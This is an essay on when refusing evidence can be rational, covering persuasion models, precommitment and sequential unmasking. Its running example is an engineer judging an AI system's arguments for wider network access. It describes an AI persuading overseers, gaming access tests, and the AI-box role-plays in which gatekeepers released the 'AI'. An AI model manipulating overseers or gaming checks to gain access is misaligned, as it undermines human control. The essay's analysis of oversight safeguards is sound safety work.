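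Lara Buchak has argued that a person who refuses free information may be rational. Evidence can mislead, and someone who dislikes risk may reasonably give that danger more weight than expected utility theory allows. Critics reply that a bookmaker could then charge such a person a dollar to withhold a true and relevant fact, which seems absurd. Ahmed and Salow take no side, concluding only that Good's theorem depends on a disputed view of risk.

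Their own counterexample concerns imprecise evidence. A clock has no markings and a single hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. At a glance, you can tell where the hand is pointing only to within one position either way. You may buy one of two 60-cent bets, or neither. One pays $1 if the number is odd, and the other pays $1 if it is even. Without looking, you think each bet has a 50% chance of winning, so you buy neither.

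Suppose you look, and the hand is at 53. Your evidence is that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you buy the bet on even and lose. If the hand is at 52, you buy the bet on odd and lose. You can work out before looking that you will lose 60 cents whatever the clock shows, so you should not look.

Ahmed and Salow argue that you could not fix this by noticing your lean towards even and betting on odd instead, because you cannot tell exactly which evidence you have. If you knew that your evidence was "52, 53 or 54", you could deduce that the hand was at 53, and nobody can read an unmarked clock that precisely. Other philosophers dispute this account of perception. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, by Bradley and Steele (2016), finds that the theorem can also fail for people whose beliefs are imprecise, such as someone who would say only that a plan's chance of being safe is between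 10 and 60 percent.

The clock example is contrived, but something similar could happen to anyone who can foresee that new information will push her judgement in the wrong direction. People facing a skilled persuader have good reason to expect this.

### A persuader who designs the evidence

A persuader cannot make an ideal reasoner worse off, even if he controls what she sees. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides what to investigate but must by law report the full result, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation. She thinks 30 percent of defendants are guilty and convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

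Without any evidence, the judge would acquit everyone, and if the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 percent of defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions by choosing an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent, and clears the other 40. An incriminating result therefore makes guilt 50 percent likely, and the judge convicts all 60, although she knows only 30 are guilty.

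She is no worse off by her own standards. If she acquitted everyone, she would get 70 verdicts right. With the evidence, she correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, which is also 70. The prosecutor gets all the benefit of the evidence. The theorem's guarantee does not extend to the defendants, however, because her 30 errors now send innocent people to prison instead of letting guilty people go free.

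An AI system could treat the engineer the same way. If it could choose a test passed by every safe plan and a quarter of unsafe ones, it would get access 40 percent of the time, although only 20 percent of plans are safe. Her expected utility would be 0, the same as if she had never looked.

An ideal reasoner's possible later beliefs must average out to her present one, because if she expected to become more confident, she should be more confident already. This limits which beliefs the prosecutor can produce in the judge. The judge ends up 50 percent sure of guilt in 60 of 100 cases and 0 percent sure in the other 40, which averages to the 30 percent she started with. The engineer can use the same rule to check herself. If she expects reading the system's arguments to leave her, on average, more in favour of access, she expects to give them too much weight.

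Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same if the prosecutor can withhold results but cannot falsify them, as long as the judge knows which investigation he ran. She can then treat his silence as a bad sign. But the model depends on decision makers "who understand how information is generated" (Kamenica 2019). The engineer lacks this understanding when she reads an argument from the system, because she doesn't know how many other arguments it considered or what it would have written if the plan had been unsafe.

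### A persuader who interprets the evidence

Persuaders often add no facts and only tell people how to interpret the facts they have. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies a listener who adopts whichever interpretation makes the known facts most probable. In one example, an entrepreneur's first two startups failed and the next three succeeded. An investor starts out believing that the entrepreneur's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. If she assumes that this chance has stayed the same throughout, she should give the sixth startup a 57 percent chance of succeeding.

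The entrepreneur tells her that he changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count. That raises the estimate to 80 percent. His story also fits the record better, since the five results had a probability of 8.3 percent if he changed then and 1.7 percent if he never changed. A listener who only compares these probabilities adopts his story, even if it is false.

She forgets that he chose the story after seeing the results. He could have said he changed after the first, third or fourth startup instead. If she averages over all four possible turning points, the evidence for a change falls from 5:1 to about 2.3:1, and she still hasn't considered how often entrepreneurs change so suddenly.

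The facts do limit what a persuader can claim. In another example, Pat thinks 20 percent of mutual funds are good and will invest in one only if it is at least 50 percent likely to be good. He believes good funds have high returns in 75 percent of years and bad funds in 25 percent. A year of high returns raises his estimate to only 43 percent, so he still won't invest.

A broker could tell Pat that only good funds have high returns. High returns would then occur only 20 percent of the time, but on Pat's view they occur 35 percent of the time. Her story fits the facts worse than his, so he rejects it. She is more persuasive if she says that good funds always have high returns and admits that bad funds do in about 19 percent of years. This fits the facts as well as Pat's view and raises his estimate of the chance that the fund is good to 57 percent, so he invests.

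Such listeners can end up worse off on average than if they had heard nothing, particularly when their own interpretation was right. They can also end up better off, as when a doctor explains a test result that a patient would otherwise have ignored. More data doesn't necessarily protect them, because a longer and more irregular record gives the persuader more patterns to choose from. Competition between persuaders only partly helps. In the model, it favours stories that make the facts look unsurprising, and people learn little from unsurprising facts. Listeners therefore tend to stay near their original beliefs even when the facts should have changed them.

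Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that listeners do not come up with their own interpretations or allow for the persuader's motives. The engineer is warier, but Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results still hold when listeners are somewhat more sceptical. She already has last year's outage records. If the system only tells her what those records mean, checking its facts will not reveal anything wrong.

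### How a worthless argument does harm

The plan in the earlier example has a 20 percent chance of being safe. If the system can write an equally impressive argument whether or not the plan is safe, the argument's likelihood ratio is 1, because the engineer is just as likely to see it if the plan is unsafe. She should stay at 20 percent and refuse access, for an expected value of 0.

Suppose she instead treats the argument as six times as likely if the plan is safe as if it is not. Her odds that the plan is safe rise from 1:4 to 6:4, or 60 percent. She grants access and thinks her expected utility is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. It is still 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, because the plan still has only a 20 percent chance of being safe.

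Suppose she knows that she should disregard the argument but succeeds only partly, as jurors and readers of retractions often do. Log odds are the natural measure of the argument's force, because separate pieces of evidence add up on that scale. If she removes half of that force, the argument multiplies her odds by the square root of 6, about 2.45, instead of by 6. Her probability rises to 38 percent and she still refuses access, so the remaining influence does no harm. But a second argument of the same kind, also half disregarded, raises her probability to 60 percent, and she grants access.

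| Share of each argument's force she removes | Belief after one argument | Belief after two | Arguments until she grants access |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 90% | 1 |
| Half | 38% | 60% | 2 |
| Three quarters | 28% | 38% | 4 |
| Nine tenths | 23% | 26% | 8 |
| All | 20% | 20% | Never |

Residual influence therefore matters when it is enough to change her decision, and repeated arguments can together change it even if each one barely affects her. Judging how dangerous this is from an average effect in an experiment also requires knowing how close people already were to changing their decision and how many more arguments they will hear.

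The table assumes that the arguments' influence doesn't fade over time. If she removes nine tenths of each argument's force and hears one argument a week, she will stay below the threshold permanently only if at least 13 percent of the accumulated influence also fades each week. Among people who talked to Hackenburg and colleagues' AI systems, about 85 percent of the effect faded in five to ten months, which would be roughly 4 to 8 percent a week at a steady rate. The effect probably fades faster at first, so the comparison is rough, but it gives her little reason to rely on forgetting.

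Refusing to read also loses something if the system is honest. Suppose an honest system would find an impressive argument for 60 percent of safe plans and 10 percent of unsafe ones, which makes a ratio of 6 correct. Reading the argument and acting on it would then be worth 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04. If the system can argue equally well for anything, the same policy is worth −0.6. A reader who always uses a ratio of 6 should therefore refuse to read unless the chance that the system is dishonest is below 1 in 16. An ideal reader would never need to refuse, since she would lower the ratio to allow for dishonesty. The numbers are invented, but they show how refusal can be the best choice for someone who knows she will give an argument too much weight.

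### Arguments one cannot fault

Scott Alexander, in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, reached a similar conclusion from his own experience. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit his theories about cosmic catastrophes, then the rebuttals, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Each seemed obviously right when he read it. He then read other eccentric historians, who were almost as convincing as Velikovsky but contradicted one another. Since they could not all be right, he concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and decided to accept what professional archaeologists believe.

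Alexander calls ignoring an argument's persuasiveness "the correct Bayesian action" when false arguments are just as persuasive as true ones, because persuasiveness then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence either way. He doesn't recommend this for every subject, and trusts his own reasoning in most of them. People who never learn to do this are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, he says, but only they can discover that something everybody believes is wrong.

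By reading rival theories, he learned roughly how gullible he was. The engineer could run the same test by asking the system to argue against wider access as well. If she finds both cases equally convincing, she learns that her sense of being convinced is weak evidence. She learns less if the case for access seems stronger, because the system may have argued the other side badly on purpose.

In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), the philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends refusal on different grounds. He argues that people can know an argument is misleading even when every step seems right to them. For example, people who cannot answer Zeno's arguments that nothing moves still know that things move. Fantl thinks you should not engage open-mindedly with an argument you know is misleading, because that involves being willing to let it change your mind. But engaging with a closed mind can deceive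 the other person, who may think she has a chance of persuading you, so it is sometimes better not to engage at all. *Let Me Think About It More*, a commentary on the book, notes that Fantl considers obligations to engage with other people's arguments as well as obligations not to.

The dispute depends on whether you still know something after you meet an argument against it that you cannot fault. Likelihood ratios help measure how much your failure to find a flaw should count. If you would probably miss the flaw in a bad argument, you are nearly as likely to find no flaw in a bad argument as in a good one, so finding none should hardly change your mind. If you are an expert who would normally find the flaw, finding none is much stronger evidence that the argument is good.

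The engineer cannot use Fantl's defence, because she thinks wider access is probably unsafe but does not know that it is. Alexander's reasoning suits her better, because it depends on what she knows about the source and her own judgement, and she can apply it without first being sure whether wider access is safe.

### The dogmatism paradox

Fantl's view is close to a paradox that Gilbert Harman published in 1973 and credited to Saul Kripke. If I know something is true, any evidence against it is evidence against a truth, and so is misleading. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading. So once I know something, I may disregard all future evidence against it. Each step looks reasonable, but the conclusion would justify any amount of dogmatism.

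Harman replied that knowledge can be lost. Suppose I know that I left a book on my desk, and then a reliable colleague tells me she saw it in the library. After hearing her report, I may no longer know where the book is. If so, I also no longer know that her report is misleading, so I am no longer permitted to disregard it.

This doesn't deal with someone who acts before the evidence arrives. While I still know where the book is, I could resolve to ignore anything I hear later, or avoid my colleague. Salow (2024), in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, calls this the strongest version of the puzzle. He writes that, on the best existing answers, people should base such decisions on probabilities and not on what they know. Good's theorem shows how this works. If I am 99 percent sure where the book is, there is still a 1 percent chance that my colleague will save me a wasted trip, and listening to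 her takes no time or effort. Her report would be worthless only if I were completely certain. But this answer works for a reasoner who will give the report its proper weight, and the engineer doubts that she will.

In *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, Beddor compares the resolution to ignore future evidence to a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day. He pays before you have to drink it, and you keep the money even if you don't. But you know that tomorrow you will have no reason to drink, so it is hard to see how you can sincerely intend to. Someone who resolves to ignore future evidence has a similar problem if she expects to see good reason to use it once she has it.

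The engineer has this problem if she plans to read the system's argument and then ignore it even if it convinces her. Refusing to read it is easier to carry out, because she doesn't have to keep following a plan she has come to think is wrong.

### Refusal protects false beliefs too

Bird points out in *Dogmatism and Dogmatism* that we can act only on what we think we know, and some of that is false. Suppose someone refuses to hear arguments against any belief she is 90 percent sure of, and her confidence is accurate. Out of every hundred such beliefs, ten are false. Her policy protects those ten as firmly as the rest and removes one of the ways she might have identified them. If she is overconfident, it protects more than ten false beliefs.

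Some philosophers therefore reject refusal altogether. In *Knowledge And Dogmatism*, Baumann (2013) argues that no amount of knowledge entitles a person to ignore evidence. In *Resistance to Evidence*, Simion argues that people have a duty to update on available evidence that is undefeated, meaning that nothing else they know takes away its force. An argument may be defeated if its source could argue equally well for the opposite conclusion, so Simion's duty need not conflict with Alexander's advice.

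Refusing arguments because of their source is safer than refusing them because of their conclusion. An engineer who rejects every argument for wider access will never learn that access is safe. If she instead gives no weight to the system's arguments on either side, test results or a colleague's analysis can still change her mind. But a conspiracy theorist also says he only distrusts the source, and he can reject newspapers, scientists and courts one at a time until nobody is left who could correct him. So the engineer also needs evidence that the system's arguments are unreliable, and other sources that could show her she is wrong.

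Ahmed and Salow suggest that, instead of looking before you decide, you make your action depend on the true answer to a question whenever you can do so for free. This can never be worse than acting without regard to the answer, because you can still plan to do the same thing whatever the answer is. The principle holds for people who dislike risk, and it does not require them to learn the answer themselves. For example, the engineer could arrange for the system to get access only if the plan passes the test that 90 percent of safe plans and 10 percent of unsafe ones pass. Someone else could run the test, and she would gain the same 0.10 without reading the system's argument. She would have to choose the test before the system could persuade her that a different one was fairer.

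## Rules and procedures fixed before listening

Precommitment means fixing how one will decide before hearing an argument that might change one's mind. For example, an engineer might decide in advance that an AI system will get network access only if its plan passes a test. She then no longer has to disregard the system's argument that the plan is safe, because access depends on the test even if the argument convinces her.

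In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. When he hears the song, he begs them to untie him, but they tie him tighter, as he had ordered. The plan works because the crew control the ropes and can't hear the song.

Most precommitments are weaker than that. Someone who makes a private resolution has only her memory and willpower to keep her to it. If she writes it down or announces it, she can still break it, but she and others can tell that she did. If somebody else enforces the rule, she can't change the outcome just by changing her mind.

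In a 1955 experiment by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, students judged the lengths of lines and heard other people give wrong answers. Students who had first written their own answer on paper went along with the others much less often than those who had written nothing. Writing the answer on a pad and then erasing it helped less. It made little difference whether the students expected to hand the paper in, so writing an answer down may help even if nobody else sees it.

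### Setting the criteria first

A persuader can change a decision by changing which facts seem important, without changing anyone's view of the facts themselves. People also do this to themselves. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of people choosing between candidates for jobs or college places. Participants who favoured a candidate because of gender or race justified the choice by inflating the value of whatever qualifications that candidate had, which let them appear unbiased, even to themselves.

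In a 2005 study by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, participants read about a man or a woman applying to be a police chief. The applicant was either streetwise or well educated. Participants saw the same strengths in the man as in the woman, but they thought a strength mattered more for the job when the man had it. In the last of the study's three experiments, some participants committed to hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's gender, and those participants showed no discrimination.

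This is the best-known evidence for fixing criteria in advance, but it is shaky. In *Creative destruction in science* (2020), Tierney, Hardy and colleagues reported a much larger study that combined materials from the first of these experiments and a 2007 follow-up. Men slightly favoured the female candidates (d = −0.128, where a positive number would mean favouring men), and women showed almost no preference (d = 0.018). Of the 194 researchers who forecast the results, 184 expected men to discriminate against women. Participants who had taken part in similar studies tended to favour the women, so some may have guessed the study's purpose and tried not to look sexist.

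The replication did not test whether having people commit to criteria removes the bias, but it does show that the bias is less reliable than it seemed. People may still skew their criteria in other directions. Participants who considered themselves especially objective chose criteria that favoured the female candidates.

Ebersole's *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (2019) provides better evidence from a different kind of judgement. In his final study, people evaluated research on whether day care or home care is better for children. Some had to say which of two research methods they considered more valid before they knew which method had produced which result. Those who had not committed themselves rejected a method when its result contradicted what they already believed. Committing beforehand eliminated this pattern. Tierney and colleagues reanalysed the data and found the same thing,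 but this is not an independent replication.

Ebersole's participants also changed their beliefs more after committing themselves. Criteria fixed in advance stop people from dismissing unwelcome evidence as well as from accepting a bad argument. The engineer who writes down what would show that access is safe must therefore be prepared to grant it if the system meets her standard. If she would refuse access anyway, she should say so beforehand, because her criteria would have no effect on her decision.

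### Supplied rules and home-made ones

*A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment* (Roy, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024) tested 30 ways of reducing bias, with more than 20,000 participants. Each participant accepted or rejected 64 applicants to an imaginary honour society. Every application included two grade averages, an interview score, a rating for recommendation letters and a photograph, which was irrelevant to merit. Half the applicants were slightly better qualified than the rest, so each decision had a correct answer.

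The table shows some of the results. The leniency gap measures how much lower a standard people set for attractive applicants, and a gap of 0 means they treated both groups alike. The repeat used new participants.

| Help before the task | Correct decisions, first round | Leniency gap, first round | Leniency gap, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| A supplied "two out of three" rule | 79.5% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
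| An exercise reinforcing supplied criteria | 74.6% | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Own criteria, based on average values | 65.7% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Own criteria, based on lowest and highest values | 67.3% | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| A spoken wish to be fair and a written plan | 68.5% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Instructions like those a judge gives a jury | 67.2% | 0.07 | Not repeated |

People who received a rule or criteria from the researchers made more correct decisions and were less biased. Those who set their own criteria sometimes became less biased but no more accurate. The written plan came from a video in which participants twice repeated that they wanted to treat candidates fairly and "only base selection on their four scores". It did not detectably reduce the bias in either round, and neither did the jury instructions in the round that tested them. Private resolutions can work in simpler tasks. Roy and colleagues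 cite an experiment in which students who had to quickly tell guns from harmless objects showed less racial bias after adopting the plan, "If I see a person, then I will ignore his race!"

The comparison slightly disadvantaged the instructions because they could not mention attractiveness. Participants who meant to ignore irrelevant information had to work out for themselves what it was. The researchers also had an advantage that the engineer may lack, because they had decided what made an applicant qualified and could choose rules to fit. Rules can also introduce errors. People who did the exercise with supplied criteria accepted only 39 percent of applicants, although the instructions said to accept about half.

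The engineer should probably not write her rule alone. A colleague who understands what makes access dangerous and has no stake in this request could write a better one.

### Recording an answer before seeing advice

Writing down an estimate preserves it, but doesn't stop the writer from changing her mind. In Ebersole's other studies, people either predicted how well they would do on a difficult anagram task or reported afterwards how well they had expected to do. Those who reported beforehand gave predictions further from their actual scores, and then revised their opinion of their own verbal ability more. Those who reported afterwards made their predictions seem more accurate than they had been, so they had less to learn from. A recorded estimate makes a surprising result harder to explain away, which is less useful if the surprise comes from a persuader rather than a good test.

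Evidence is mixed on whether advice has more influence when people see it before forming their own opinion. Christina Rader, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick reported in 2015 that people who saw typical advice first tended to push away from it. They were less likely to end up close to the advice than people who answered first and then revised.

Studies of advice from AI systems have been more favourable to answering first. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and her colleagues tested several ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including requiring them to answer on their own first. As a group, these methods reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, though people disliked using them. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and his colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely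 to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

The radiologists' result suggests that a recorded answer works partly by making people stubborn, so the engineer should expect to miss some good advice. She can miss less of it by deciding in advance to take any large disagreement with the system to a colleague.

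People often depart from written plans, even public ones. Preregistration, for example, is meant to stop psychologists from choosing whichever analysis gives the best result. Aline Claesen and her colleagues checked the first studies to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*, between 2015 and 2017. Of the 27 studies, 25 departed from their plans, and only one of those disclosed every departure. Many of the changes may have been sensible, but readers could not judge changes they didn't know about. Anyone could have compared the public plans with the articles, but hardly anybody did, so publishing the plans did little to enforce them.

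### Sequential unmasking

Forensic laboratories have a procedure that controls what an examiner records and when she learns more. The fingerprint experiments suggested that a confession or an earlier match can sway an examiner when a print is hard to read. The suspect's print causes a subtler problem because the examiner needs it to do her job. After seeing it, she may start to find its features in a blurred print from the crime scene.

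A group of scientists and lawyers proposed sequential unmasking for DNA evidence in 2008. In 2015, Itiel Dror and several co-authors set out a version for other comparisons, called linear sequential unmasking. For a fingerprint, it works roughly like this:

1. A case manager who knows the whole case gives the examiner only the print from the crime scene. The manager holds back the suspect's print, and leaves out facts like a confession altogether.
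2. The examiner decides whether the print is clear enough to use and marks the features she can see. She also notes how sure she is of them.
3. She files this record.
4. The manager then gives her the suspect's print, and she compares the two.
5. She may revise her first analysis only within limits. The original record stays on file, she documents each change, and she may not change features she had marked with high confidence.

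The examiner doesn't have to disregard anything in the second step, because she hasn't yet seen the suspect's print. By the time she sees it, she has a record that she and others can use to check her conclusions. The FBI adopted part of this procedure after it wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield's print to one from the Madrid bombings. Its examiners must now complete and document their analysis of a crime-scene print before they look at a suspect's.

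Bradford Ulery and his colleagues showed in 2015 why limits on revision matter. They had 170 examiners mark up fingerprints before and during comparison. In 90 percent of declared matches, the examiner had added or removed features after seeing the second print. One examiner declared a false match after adding almost all of the matching features during the comparison.

But many revisions were correct. Examiners sometimes judged a print too poor to support a match, then matched it correctly after seeing a clear print for comparison. A strict ban on revisions would have prevented those matches. The results therefore support recording revisions more strongly than banning them. They also don't show how much sequential unmasking reduces errors. Measuring that would require randomly assigning examiners to work with or without it on prints whose true source the researchers know. There is still little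 evidence of that kind, so the argument for the procedure is based mostly on its logic and low cost.

The engineer could work in the same order. Before opening the system's proposal, she would study the outage records, write down what caused the outages and what access the system needs, and note how sure she is of each point. She would then read the proposal and log every change she makes to her notes. If she recorded nearly all her reasons for granting access after reading the proposal, she has good grounds to stop and ask someone else.

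### Keyholders who gave in

In 2002, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky began a series of role-plays to answer people who said they could safely keep a dangerous AI confined and just talk to it. He played the AI, and the other player, the gatekeeper, had said that no argument would persuade him to let it out. They talked by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could resist in any way he liked, including by refusing to be convinced, but had to keep talking until the time was up. Yudkowsky could not offer him real-world money or favours.

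The first two gatekeepers let Yudkowsky out. He later wrote that he had played three more games, for stakes of thousands of dollars, and won one and lost two before he stopped.

Five games are too few to estimate how often people give in, and the gatekeepers had volunteered. The players agreed not to publish the transcripts, so nobody else can tell what persuaded the three gatekeepers who lost. Their reasons may have been peculiar to the game. For example, a gatekeeper might have let the "AI" out to make other people take the danger seriously, which would be no reason to release a real one. The games are anecdotes that show only that people may fail to keep a stated resolution. Each gatekeeper both heard the argument and had the power to release the "AI", and nobody else could hold him to his resolution.

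### Five policies compared

The engineer has at least five ways to deal with the system's arguments.

| Policy | What the listener must do | What she loses if the argument is true | How the policy fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to hear it | Avoid the argument, including second-hand versions | All the useful information in it | She misses a real fault, or colleagues repeat the argument to her |
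| Hear it and decide freely | Work out how much to trust a skilled source with its own aims | Nothing, if she weighs it correctly | She gives it too much weight |
| Hear it and try to disregard it | Decide as if she had never heard it | Any improvement it would have made to her decision | Some influence remains, or she overcorrects |
| Hear it under a fixed rule | Follow the rule even when it seems wrong | Anything the rule doesn't take into account | She chose a bad rule, the system learns to satisfy it, or she makes an exception |
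| One person hears it, another decides on independently checked claims | The listener passes on claims without arguing for them, and the decider avoids the argument | Truths that nobody can check, and some time | True but selected claims mislead the decider, or the listener starts to campaign |

Others can see whether the engineer followed a fixed rule, but not whether she disregarded an argument. With a fixed rule, she also doesn't have to judge how much the argument has influenced her.

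A fixed rule depends on the quality of its test, however. In the earlier example, where 20 percent of plans are safe, granting access only after a pass was worth 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10. Suppose the system learns how the test works and gets 30 percent of its unsafe plans through. The rule is then worth 0.18 − 0.24 = −0.06, and she would do better to refuse every plan, as she would whenever more than 22.5 percent of unsafe plans pass. She should therefore fix the test early but keep its details from the system, or have someone else choose at random from several tests.

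Dividing the work between two people is slower but suits cases where no single test can settle the question. Suppose the system argues that it needs wider access because a router accepts commands from anyone. The listener passes on only the claim about the router. A technician tests the router, finds the fault and repairs it, and the decider never reads the argument for access. The company can then act on a true warning without granting the request that came with it.

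Checking each claim does not reveal whether contrary evidence was left out. When Costello and colleagues restricted a language model to accurate claims, its case for conspiracy theories still persuaded people a little. If the system lists five outages that wider access would have prevented, the checker should verify all five, then search the year's records for outages that wider access would have caused. The decider should also know that the list came from a source with an interest in the result. She shouldn't be told how impressive the listener found it, because the listener is no better protected from the argument's influence than anyone else who has read it.

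### Changing the rule

A rule that nobody can change will eventually do harm, for example if the company redesigns its network and the old test no longer measures anything important. But if the engineer can change the rule whenever she is convinced it is wrong, the system can get it changed just by convincing her.

With the same numbers, allowing exceptions can make the policy much worse. Of every 100 plans, 18 safe ones and 8 unsafe ones pass the original test, while 2 safe ones and 72 unsafe ones fail. If she overrules a failed test whenever the system's argument convinces her, and it convinces her half the time whether or not the plan is safe, she accepts 1 more safe plan and 36 more unsafe ones. The value of her policy then falls from 0.10 to −0.25. Overruling the test would raise that value only if the arguments were more than 36 times as likely to convince her about a safe plan that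 failed as about an unsafe one, and few people could claim to judge an untrusted persuader that well.

The authority to change the rule should therefore belong to someone who has not heard the argument, like Odysseus's crew. The system could then try to persuade her instead, so it should have no way to reach her, directly or through the engineer. She should ask for evidence that does not depend on the system, such as a record showing that the test passed plans that later caused damage. A change should apply only to later requests. Otherwise the engineer could lose an argument about one plan and get the rule rewritten in time to approve it.

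A waiting period can also help if the system can't send more arguments in the meantime. The company has to decide beforehand what happens during the wait. Refusing access is a sensible default when delay would do little harm. If the system reports that an attacker is already inside the network, delay could be very harmful, and the rule should name a person who can investigate at once without giving the system anything it requested.
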